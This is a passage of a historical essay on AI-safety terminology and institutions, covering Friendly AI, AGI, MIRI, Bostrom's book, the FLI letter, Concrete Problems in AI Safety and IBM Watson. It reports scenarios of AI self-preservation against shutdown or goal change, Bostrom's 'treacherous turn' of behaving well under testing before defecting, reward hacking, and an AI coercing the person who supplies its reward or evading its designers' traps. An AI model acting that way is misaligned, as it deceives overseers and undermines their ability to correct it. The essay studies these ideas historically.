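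Yudkowsky discussed a stock objection in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a computer, killing everyone. He replied that the story only works because everyone who hears it knows that this is unfriendly. People have something in their heads that lets them judge such cases, and an AI that fully understood it might not need a crude definition of friendliness. This is a good point about understanding, but a machine could understand what people would object to and still not care, so the hard part is connecting the knowledge to the goal. Yudkowsky later became far more pessimistic about anyone managing this.

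The name "Friendly" caused trouble because it suggests good manners. Even the people who wanted a more careful discussion started from the movies. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, explained the term by contrast with the hostile machines in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

### AGI without the warning

Gubrud's phrase had no influence at first, and the people who made it popular came up with it independently. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, around 2002 he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about approaches to human-level AI. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked "a certain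 pizazz", he recalled in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), but nobody had offered anything better. He learned about Gubrud only later.

Goertzel wanted a separate name because most AI systems did one thing. A chess program can only play chess, so making it stronger doesn't obviously bring anyone closer to a machine with broad abilities. He rejected the existing term "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", insulted the people who had built very good narrow systems, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The word "general" also recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that no real intelligence is completely general and that nobody has a clear definition of "intelligence".

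Gubrud had used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a warning about the next world war. Goertzel used it with much the same meaning, but for something he wanted to build. Evidently, people can use the term whatever their view of the risks. AGI conferences began in 2008, and Legg took the idea into industry when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

### The AAAI panel

The mainstream of the field responded in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the president of AAAI, set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", among other things, and cited I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion as one source of those concerns.

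The panel had 25 members, almost all of them leading AI researchers. They included Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, but not Yudkowsky, Goertzel or Bostrom. Some members had worked on machine safety. Oren Etzioni had issued the call for safe softbots, Milind Tambe had answered it, and Diana Spears had written *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* under the name Diana Gordon.

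Nineteen of the panelists met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the place partly to echo a 1975 meeting there, at which biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed how different the situations were. The biologists had been in a hurry because they could suddenly modify genes and had just agreed to a moratorium, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

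The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that had studied these ideas suggested telling the public how unlikely they were. But panelists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that people could study how likely it was.

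The other groups looked at shorter-term problems. One recommended work on privacy, machines that explain their reasoning, and defenses against malware that learns about its victims. Another discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes an accident, and what happens when a machine without feelings appears to care about someone.

This was a reasonable list, and the items on malware and imitation emotions look farsighted now. The reassurance was weaker. The chairs wanted scientists to share the "rationale" for their comfort, but the only one given in the interim report was the slow pace of progress, which stopped being a good reason about three years later, when AlexNet appeared.

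The reassurance didn't reach the newspapers either. The New York Times ran its 2009 story under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, which nearly reversed the panel's conclusion. Horvitz told the paper that technologists were replacing religion, and he compared their ideas about the singularity to the Rapture.

### The Singularity Institute changes its name

Private donors had kept the Singularity Institute going. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered $100,000 in 2006 to match other donations and gave more than $1 million over the years. Another donor, the computing author James Martin, endowed the school at Oxford University where Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. These sums were small compared with what companies were spending on AI, but no government was funding work on superintelligence.

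In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI (2013), a separate organization called Singularity University had bought its annual conference, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. In the market research it then did on a new name, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and they recommended something general. Some supporters might complain that the new name didn't express what the institute did, but the institute called this "a feature, not a bug".

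The institute changed its name for a stated purpose and kept its mission word for word. This isn't a clean test of the effect of a new name, because the institute also gave up its conference and its training in rational thinking to concentrate on technical research, but the result is still informative. Three years later, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the best-known paper on the subject, put MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and described its work as more philosophical than practical. Machine-learning researchers still classified MIRI by what it did, even though any university department could have used its new name.

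Donors also distinguished between the name and the work. Open Philanthropy, which gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, granted MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. The same year it gave Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, about $5.5 million for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Both MIRI and the center worked on how to keep advanced machines under control. By July 2022, MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

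### Bostrom's book

Bostrom made the fullest case for worry in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), which became a bestseller. His argument starts with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and adds three claims.

He argued first that intelligence and goals are independent, so making a machine smarter won't make it kinder. A machine can be extremely good at achieving its goal even if the goal is pointless, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

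Almost any goal gives a machine the same intermediate goals. A machine told to make paperclips will make more of them if it has more money, computers and raw materials. It will make fewer if somebody switches it off or gives it a new goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. In Bostrom's account, the machine resists its owners because that is the best way to carry out their instructions. Wiener had not explained why a machine would disobey.

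Finally, a machine's good behavior in tests may be weak evidence that it is safe. A machine with bad goals might behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and stop once it is strong enough not to need their approval. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". It is the most troubling part of the argument because engineers usually rely on tests to find out whether something is safe.

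The argument depends heavily on speed. If machines pass the human level over decades, people can learn from the failures of weaker machines, whereas in Bostrom's fast scenarios they get one attempt. The argument also depends on advanced machines pursuing a fixed goal single-mindedly. Idealized agents in decision theory do this, but nobody knew whether real systems would. Bostrom had no experiments to cite in 2014, and he presented much of the book as speculation.

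In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had recently helped to start the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer group that worked on such risks.

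### "Robust and beneficial"

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and worried outsiders together at a conference in Puerto Rico, and on 11 January it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter says that AI is progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should work on making it "robust and beneficial". Its most pointed sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in it, and "control" appears only in "control theory", a branch of engineering.

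More than 8,000 people signed, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Goertzel, Musk and Hawking, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun of Facebook, the founders of DeepMind and IBM's vice president for cognitive computing. At least eight of the AAAI panel's 25 members signed, including both chairs.

The letter's requests went little further than the panel's 2009 call for research on verifying the behavior of complex systems, so skeptics could sign it without changing their views. Etzioni signed it and continued to doubt that superintelligence was near. The letter's wording allowed people to support the same research while disagreeing completely about why it mattered.

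*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the longer document behind the letter, was more explicit. It put jobs, law, privacy and weapons first, along with computer science under four headings: verification, validity, security and control. To illustrate validity, it described a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can dump out its dirt and clean it up again forever. Even if a programmer proved that the robot meets its specification, nobody could prove that the specification is what people wanted.

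Machines that surpass people came second. To persuade doubters, Russell and colleagues noted that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They argued that a modest investment in safety makes sense even if superhuman AI is unlikely, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. The comparison is fair about the odds, but an insurance company has to pay if the house burns down, and nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would help with machines that didn't exist yet.

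### The first grants

On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk had already been alarmed about the danger for months, but the letter gave his concern the support of respected researchers.

FLI held a competition for the first $6 million or so. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and described the competition as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. FLI chose 37 varied projects from nearly 300 applicants. A MIRI researcher received money to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Manuela Veloso, another member of the AAAI panel, received money to make machines explain their decisions. Other grants included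 $136,000 for a study of human control over weapons and $1.5 million for an Oxford-Cambridge policy center.

The first grant round for making modern AI safe provided about $7 million over three years, little money for a field that companies were rushing to invest in. Google had reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind the year before. Prompted by its expert reviewers, FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants considered withdrawing. Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might explain why some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds and why deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was underrepresented among the grants.

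The grant program's larger effect was on the people involved. Dario Amodei, a physicist turned machine-learning researcher, helped Open Philanthropy review the applications, and Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, received a grant. In 2016 they and four others wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that brought safety into machine learning. By then Musk, Sam Altman and others had announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges and the stated aim of ensuring that advanced AI benefited everyone.

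### Mars and the Terminator

Ng, by then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply to these concerns in March 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell later answered that developing AI was like working on a plan to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe there.

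Russell's version is better because companies such as DeepMind were trying to build general intelligence. Ng's version also attributes the word "evil" to the other side, although neither Wiener's bottle factory nor Bostrom's paperclip machine needs malice to do harm. Ng's remaining claim, about timing, was respectable in 2015, when the best systems recognized photographs and played video games, but it is much harder to defend in 2026.

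People on both sides complained about the pictures of the Terminator that newspapers often printed beside these stories. In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) cited the clumsiness of real robots against the fears of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, which he described as fears of "self-aware machines out to do harm". Gubrud had said in 1997 that such machines needn't be conscious. Nor would a superintelligence need physical dexterity to do harm if it could send email. The letter's softer wording didn't help with the press, which reported FLI's grants under headlines such as *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

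According to Horvitz (2014), the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University grew directly out of the AAAI panel. Peter Stone, a former member of the panel, chaired the group that wrote the study's first report in September 2016. The group found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and concentrated on transport, health care, jobs and similar subjects up to 2030.

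The Stanford group's finding covered only imminent threats, so it could be right about 2016 without answering Bostrom or Russell and colleagues. Bostrom had not said that the threat was imminent, and Russell and colleagues had asked only whether the chance was too small to bother with.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei, Olah, Christiano and co-authors at Google Brain, Stanford and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design. They noted that public discussion had highlighted extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They thought a useful discussion didn't require those scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation.

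They described five problems with the help of an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to do its job.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns points for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to tell a candy wrapper from a lost cellphone, and can't keep asking people.
- **Safe exploration:** it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
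- **Distributional shift:** it learns to clean an office and then goes to work in a factory.

Side effects are an example of an old worry in new language. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for every second it moves. The direct route takes 3 seconds and breaks a vase, while going around the vase takes 5 seconds. The direct route scores 7 points and the detour scores 5, so the robot breaks the vase. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also need penalties for scratched walls, shorted sockets and any other damage the robot could do. Weld and Etzioni's softbot had the same limitation.

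Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalizing change in general. In the simplest version, the robot would maximize

*R − λ × d(s, s₀)*

Here *R* is the reward for the task, *s₀* is the state of the room at the start and *s* is its state now. The function *d* measures how different the two states are, and *λ* sets how much the difference matters. Suppose the penalty is 2 points for moving the box and another 4 for breaking the vase. The direct route now scores 7 − 6 = 1 and the detour scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the robot goes around the vase even though no one mentioned vases.

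If the penalty for moving the box were 6 points, the detour would score −1 and the robot would do better by standing still. A worse problem is that the formula penalizes every difference from the starting state, whoever caused it. This gives the robot a reason to resist the ordinary activity of the people around it, for example by removing a cup that an office worker has put on a desk.

The obvious repair is to compare the room with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing:

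*R − λ × d(s, s_nothing)*

The cup would be there in either case, so it no longer counts. But "doing nothing" is hard to define. If the robot is already carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping may be the most destructive thing it can do. The result also depends on how *d* represents the world, since a spinning fan can count as either unchanging or constantly changing.

Another idea was to penalize influence, so that the robot would avoid being in a position to do damage. For example, it wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure called empowerment roughly measures how precisely an agent's choices can affect its future. But a button that cuts power to a million homes offers only two choices, so it counts as a single bit of influence. A robot penalized for influence might also smash the vase now to lose the option of breaking it later.

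Amodei and colleagues proposed simple experiments on these problems without claiming to have solved them. One was to put a robot in a simulated room full of vases and see whether it could learn to avoid them without instructions. Graduate students could start on this kind of work right away, which was not true of designing a Friendly AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and describes a later set of tests in small simulated worlds, called AI Safety Gridworlds. In one of them, an agent has to reach its destination without changing its surroundings in a way it can't reverse. By 2020 there was enough research on side effects for a survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, to sort them into types.

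Much of the material in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came from the people whose scenarios it had set aside. The paper credited an informal discussion of "low impact agents" to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. "Reward hacking" was a broader version of what Yudkowsky and others had called "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own source of reward. The paper also covered loss of control, though less prominently. It described how a machine that gets its reward from a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. It also described how a capable enough machine could notice the traps its designers have set and avoid them while doing harm elsewhere, which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Self-improvement, the basis of Good's and Yudkowsky's arguments, was not among the problems the paper listed.

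### How much the wording did

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first victory over a professional Go player in January 2016, a year after Musk's donation, so it can't explain the letter or the grants. The victory may have helped motivate *Concrete Problems*, which mentioned Go among the recent advances that made safety worth studying.

Selman, who had chaired the skeptical panel, gave a different explanation in slides for FLI. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the general view in 2009 was that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field seemed alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason, he said, was that machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning programs, assuming somebody else would supply the perception, and now they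 could connect the two. Selman also mentioned deep learning, whose success many researchers had not expected, and unprecedented commercial investment in the field.

That is one person's account, but Selman had watched the change from the inside and did not credit it to better vocabulary. Selman, a former head of the AAAI panel, even used Yudkowsky's phrase "Friendly AI" in front of colleagues to describe building safeguards into a system's design, which suggests that the label had not been the main obstacle.

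The wording probably mattered more to who joined in. Hinton, LeCun and Etzioni could all sign a letter about robust and beneficial AI, but it is hard to imagine all three signing one about superintelligence. A machine-learning student could submit a conference paper on side effects without first defending the idea of an intelligence explosion. The more alarming term "superintelligence" also helped raise money. Musk was responding to the book *Superintelligence* when he gave the money for the 2015 grants, which would not have happened otherwise.

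The best comparison for *Concrete Problems* is Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, which it cited and which described much the same problem in ordinary technical language. Weld and Etzioni were respected researchers, but their paper led to only a handful of follow-ups. Amodei and colleagues used no gentler vocabulary, but they had learning machines that already exploited bugs in video games to win, employers that were spending heavily on such machines, and donors who were ready to fund the next paper.

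## Cognitive computing at IBM, 2011 to 2022

While Musk and Hawking were warning about artificial intelligence, IBM was trying to sell it to banks and hospitals. The company preferred the name "cognitive computing" and promised that cognitive systems would help people and never act on their own. DARPA had used almost the same name ten years earlier for machines meant to be autonomous.

### DARPA's cognitive systems

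In 2002 DARPA revived the computing office that Licklider had once run. Its new leaders argued in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (Brachman and Lemnios, 2002) that computers had become too complex for people to understand or maintain. They proposed cognitive systems that would learn from experience, explain what they were doing, look after themselves and be "capable of acting autonomously". The first would be assistants for executives and military commanders.

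According to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005), DARPA had $149.8 million for "Cognitive Computing Systems" that year and expected to spend about twice as much in 2011. DARPA promised systems with far more autonomy than existing ones and with "self-awareness", which seems to have meant that a program could check its own work and change its approach.

From 2008 DARPA paid IBM to develop chips modeled on the brain, a project that IBM called cognitive computing. Wladawsky-Berger (2011), who took part in a colloquium for IBM's centenary that October, listed cognitive computing and big data among the colloquium's four "Grand Challenges". By then IBM also had a famous machine, Watson, that it could describe with the same term.

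### How Watson answered a question

IBM began building Watson around 2005. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players in the history of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* One of the clues its builders used to explain it was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson handled a clue like this in about three seconds:

1. It analyzed the grammar to work out what kind of answer the clue called for. Here the word "he" points to a man.
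2. It searched a stored library of about 200 million pages and collected possible answers, often hundreds of them. Both Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford would come up.
3. It looked for evidence about each candidate and ran more than 100 scoring programs. One might check the date and another the grammar. The sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on September 8, 1974" contains both names, so the grammar has to show who received the pardon.
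4. It combined the scores into a single confidence and pressed the buzzer only if the best answer's confidence was high enough.

The last step used a formula of roughly this form:

*confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …))*

Each *f* is a score from one of the programs, and each *w* is a weight. The formula turns the weighted total into a confidence between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50 percent, 2 gives about 88 percent, and −2 gives about 12 percent. Watson learned the weights from thousands of old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers.

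Haigh summarizes this in Communications of the ACM, writing that Watson found phrases in its database that were statistically similar to the clue. The summary leaves out a lot of clever engineering but conveys the main point, that Watson could name Nixon with little information about what a pardon is.

Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city with one airport named after a World War II hero and another after a battle. Both human players answered Chicago, while Watson answered Toronto. It had learned from old clues that category titles are a poor guide to the type of answer, so it gave "U.S. Cities" little weight. But it gave its answer low confidence, and it had bet only $947. Watson was often good at estimating when it might be wrong, which would be valuable in a medical adviser.

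### "Watson is a fraud"

IBM's advertising was less cautious. In a 2015 commercial Watson told Bob Dylan that it could read 800 million pages per second, and that his main themes were that "time passes" and "love fades". IBM said that cognitive systems "understand, reason and learn", and that its customers could "outthink cancer".

Roger Schank, an AI researcher who had spent decades trying to get computers to understand language, called Watson a fraud in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015). Anyone who remembered the 1960s, he wrote, knew that Bob Dylan was a protest singer, but a computer counting words would miss this because the songs rarely name what they are protesting against. He was also sure that if someone told Watson a friend was buying a lot of sleeping pills, it would miss the suicide risk that a person would notice. In his view, reasoning requires goals,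 plans and an understanding of what other people believe.

Schank had a stake in the argument, having founded the company Cognitive Systems in 1981 and published the book *The Cognitive Computer* in 1984. He complained that IBM liked his words but hadn't read his work. He was right about the advertising. Watson's weighing of evidence might count as reasoning in a narrow sense, but winning a quiz was no evidence that it could outthink cancer. His broader doubts about learning from words have held up badly, since language models learned mostly from text and easily recognize the danger in his sleeping-pill example. He also predicted that an AI winter was coming soon.

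Critics of Watson mostly doubted its results, but IBM's defenders tended to respond by stressing the importance of problems such as cancer. In May 2017 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called Watson "a joke" on television and made fun of its name. The next month an IBM spokeswoman told Fortune that no serious person could conclude that Watson wasn't working on some of society's most significant issues and making progress (Darrow, 2017, *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*).

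### "Cognitive, not 'artificial'"

CRA's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* is a version of a 2015 white paper by John Kelly, the head of IBM Research. Kelly complained that Hollywood had co-opted artificial intelligence and the media had mischaracterized it. He believed the technology's future would be "cognitive, not 'artificial'". Cognitive systems would "reason with purpose", but without "either sentience or autonomy". People would supply the goals, common sense and ethical values. Kelly described the controversy over AI as the latest round of an old debate between people who believe in progress and people who fear it.

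IBM admitted that it chose its words partly to calm people down. Banavar wrote in *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* in September 2016 that perhaps the biggest obstacle to quelling the general anxiety about AI was "semantic". The term "artificial intelligence" suggested copying human thought, so IBM and others had "chosen to use different language", such as "cognitive computing" or "augmented intelligence". The second phrase recalled Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had written about "augmenting human intellect" in 1962.

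IBM may have had older reasons too. An unnamed commenter on Schank's blog recalled working at IBM's research laboratory in 1979, when researchers on language understanding avoided the name AI for fear that the company would shut them down. This is one person's memory, but it fits with IBM's view that its speech group wasn't doing AI.

However, IBM never completely gave up the name AI. Haigh notes that Watson's branding presented it as artificial intelligence. Kelly claimed that Watson's victory marked the end of the AI winter, and Banavar used "artificial intelligence" in the title of a paper explaining why IBM preferred other terms. Customers heard both names, so it's hard to know what effect the softer one had on them.

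### What the 2017 principles covered

On 17 January 2017 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented a set of principles at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017). "We say cognitive, not AI, because we are augmenting intelligence," she said, as quoted in TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*.

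In *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, IBM promised to design its technology to augment human intelligence. It would make clear when it was using AI, where the data and expertise came from, and how it had trained the systems. Customers would own their business models and intellectual property, and IBM would work with them to protect their data. It would also help students and workers learn the skills for new kinds of jobs.

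These concerns were real, and IBM had good reason to raise them because it sold to other companies. A bank won't hand over its records if it thinks the insights will go to a competitor. The promise to augment people also naturally raised the subject of jobs, though IBM's answers were reassuring. Kelly saw no reason to believe that new technology would destroy more valuable work than it created, since it never had before.

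IBM addressed loss of control much more briefly. It wrote in its principles that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". IBM said it based this position on science as well as principle, but it cited no research. The press noticed the reassurance. IT World Canada, for example, ran the headline *IBM CEO assures us that AI won’t attain consciousness*.

Consciousness was irrelevant, since a machine can do harm without it. The claim about agency was a poor prediction. A program's owner partly decides how much it may do without approval, and DARPA had paid for systems that would need less human intervention. IBM itself now sells AI agents that carry out tasks for businesses.

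Researchers at IBM were more open to these questions than the principles suggest. Banavar, IBM's vice president for cognitive computing, had signed the 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI. In his paper, he wrote that AI systems should have values aligned with those of humans. He compared writing rules, which gives people tight control but copes badly with uncertainty, with having the machine learn values by watching people, which risks misreading their behavior. He also wanted people to keep checking deployed systems for unexpected behavior. But he defined AGI as a self-aware machine with every human ability, including consciousness, and considered it too far off to contemplate. This made it easy to set aside the possibility of a capable machine that isn't conscious.

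In June 2018 the American Medical Association adopted its first policy on AI in health care. It took up IBM's phrase "augmented intelligence" to stress that the software should assist doctors. Although it used this gentle name, the association still called for clinically validated systems, transparency and steps against bias.

### The MD Anderson audit

In 2012 IBM began working with the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston on a system that would recommend treatments and match patients to clinical trials. The center spent $62.1 million and skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to an audit described in The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Ars Technica reported that about $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consulting firm PwC. The center paid some bills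 regardless of whether it had received the services. It also spent donations before receiving them, which left a deficit of $11.59 million.

The audit assessed purchasing practices, not Watson's value, as IBM fairly pointed out in its reply. It did not find that Watson gave dangerous advice. Staff told the auditors that the system had been nearly 90 percent accurate in a lung cancer pilot but needed significant updates before they could test it further. The center had changed its medical-records software, and Watson wasn't compatible with the new version.

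The label "research" did affect the project's oversight. Lynda Chin, who led the work, argued that it was a research project, not an information-technology project, and didn't put it through the approval process for information-technology projects. The auditors thought the technology department should have been in charge. A project called "artificial intelligence" could have used the "research" label to avoid that process just as easily.

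### Watson for Oncology

IBM's other cancer project became a commercial product, Watson for Oncology. Developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, it marked a patient's treatment options green for recommended, orange for an alternative and red for not recommended. In September 2017, the medical news site STAT reported that hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient for Watson products.

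STAT's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* found that Watson's recommendations came entirely from the Sloan Kettering doctors who trained it. Watson searched the medical literature only to give the doctor using it background and supporting studies. The product was closer to MYCIN than to the machine that had won *Jeopardy!*, because it relied on the judgment of a few specialists. Such a system can be very useful, but it isn't what IBM was advertising, and staff at one Florida hospital told patients they were getting a "worldwide consultation".

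The following July, STAT published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), which described internal presentations by Andrew Norden, an oncologist who had been deputy health chief of IBM Watson Health. STAT reported that IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples" of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. In one case, Watson recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding.

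According to the presentations, the training was largely to blame. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, meaning patients they had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer.

The documents didn't mention any harm to patients, and Sloan Kettering believed that the bleeding man was part of a system test. It also defended the synthetic cases, since old records show treatments that doctors may no longer recommend. IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). It pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year and to 230 hospitals that had used its oncology and genomics products in the care of more than 84,000 patients, though wide use doesn't show that the advice was safe.

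The best criticism of IBM is that it fell short of its own standards. In January 2017 it promised to disclose how it trained its systems, but product information dated 15 February 2017 still said that Watson for Oncology drew on "thousands of historical cases". Banavar had also written that AI systems should be able to explain their recommendations, which MYCIN could already do in the 1970s. But Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a drug he wouldn't normally use for the patient, cited a study of a different kind of patient, and couldn't tell him why.

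Whether Watson augmented doctors, as IBM had promised, also depended on who used it. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. Their patients may well have received better care than before. But doctors who can't judge the advice have little control over it, even though they make the final decision.

### Who tested it

In 2017 STAT found no independent study of whether Watson for Oncology worked, although IBM had been selling it for three years. All but one of the studies came from paying customers, had IBM staff among their authors, or both. Most measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. The rate was as high as 96 percent for some cancers in some countries, but only about 33 percent at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy the system. Agreement is a weak test because it doesn't show whether patients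 do better. MYCIN's builders had arranged a blind comparison with specialists, even though no hospital was using their program.

Norden told STAT that a clinical trial was unnecessary, since nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes either. He had given a different reason in a June 2017 presentation inside IBM. The design of the agreement studies made negative findings unlikely, he said, while a rigorous study at that point could be "embarrassing at best" and seriously harm the business.

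No regulator required IBM to run one. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of December 2016, exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. IBM had lobbied for an exemption. The law distinguishes between helping a professional and replacing one, much as the term "augmented intelligence" does, but it would have applied whatever IBM called the product.

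IBM funded some work on the ethics of AI. By 2016 it had an internal Cognitive Ethics Board, a training course for employees and a research program on responsible development. This work did not include independent testing. The Danish hospital ran its own check before buying, Texas paid for an audit of the spending, and STAT's reporters did much of the other outside checking.

The name "cognitive computing" probably didn't delay this scrutiny by much. It was reassuring about robots taking over, but it was also a bold claim about ability, which attracted critics like Schank. IBM's control of the evidence, the lack of any required trial, and the attitude of some customers better explain the delay. A doctor at the Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases. Other companies were labeling all kinds of software "AI" at the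 time, and there is little sign that buyers examined it more carefully.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of Watson Health's data and software to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. IBM didn't disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion. In 2016 it had paid $2.6 billion for Truven, one of the companies it bought to build up the business. The new owner renamed the business Merative. IBM kept the Watson brand for other products and still promises to augment human intelligence, but in its current principles it calls the technology that will do this simply "AI".

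## From AI safety to AI security, 2021 to 2026

In August 2021, more than 100 researchers at Stanford University proposed the name "foundation models" for a newer kind of system, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). One such system, OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before, could do a passable job on a wide range of tasks, including many it had not been explicitly trained to do.

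Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to particular jobs. The initial training usually needs no human labeling, because the answers are already in the data. For example, developers can hide a word in a sentence, have the model predict it, and adjust the model when the prediction is wrong. They can adapt the trained model with further training or, in GPT-3's case, just by giving it written instructions.

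The Stanford group rejected "language model" as too narrow, because the same methods worked on images and proteins. "Pretrained model" described the technique but not its importance, and "general-purpose model" didn't convey that the model was unfinished. The group chose "foundation" partly to bring safety to mind, since badly built foundations are "a recipe for disaster", but admitted that nobody knew whether these particular foundations were sound. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models castles in the air at a Stanford workshop that month.

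The harm that Bommasani and colleagues put first follows from the metaphor of a foundation. If a hundred companies build their hiring software on one model, and that model undervalues women's résumés, all hundred products may inherit the fault. Their chapters on society covered inequity, misuse, the environment, law, economics and ethics. They put the chapter on AI safety and alignment with the chapters on technology.

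### "Frontier AI"

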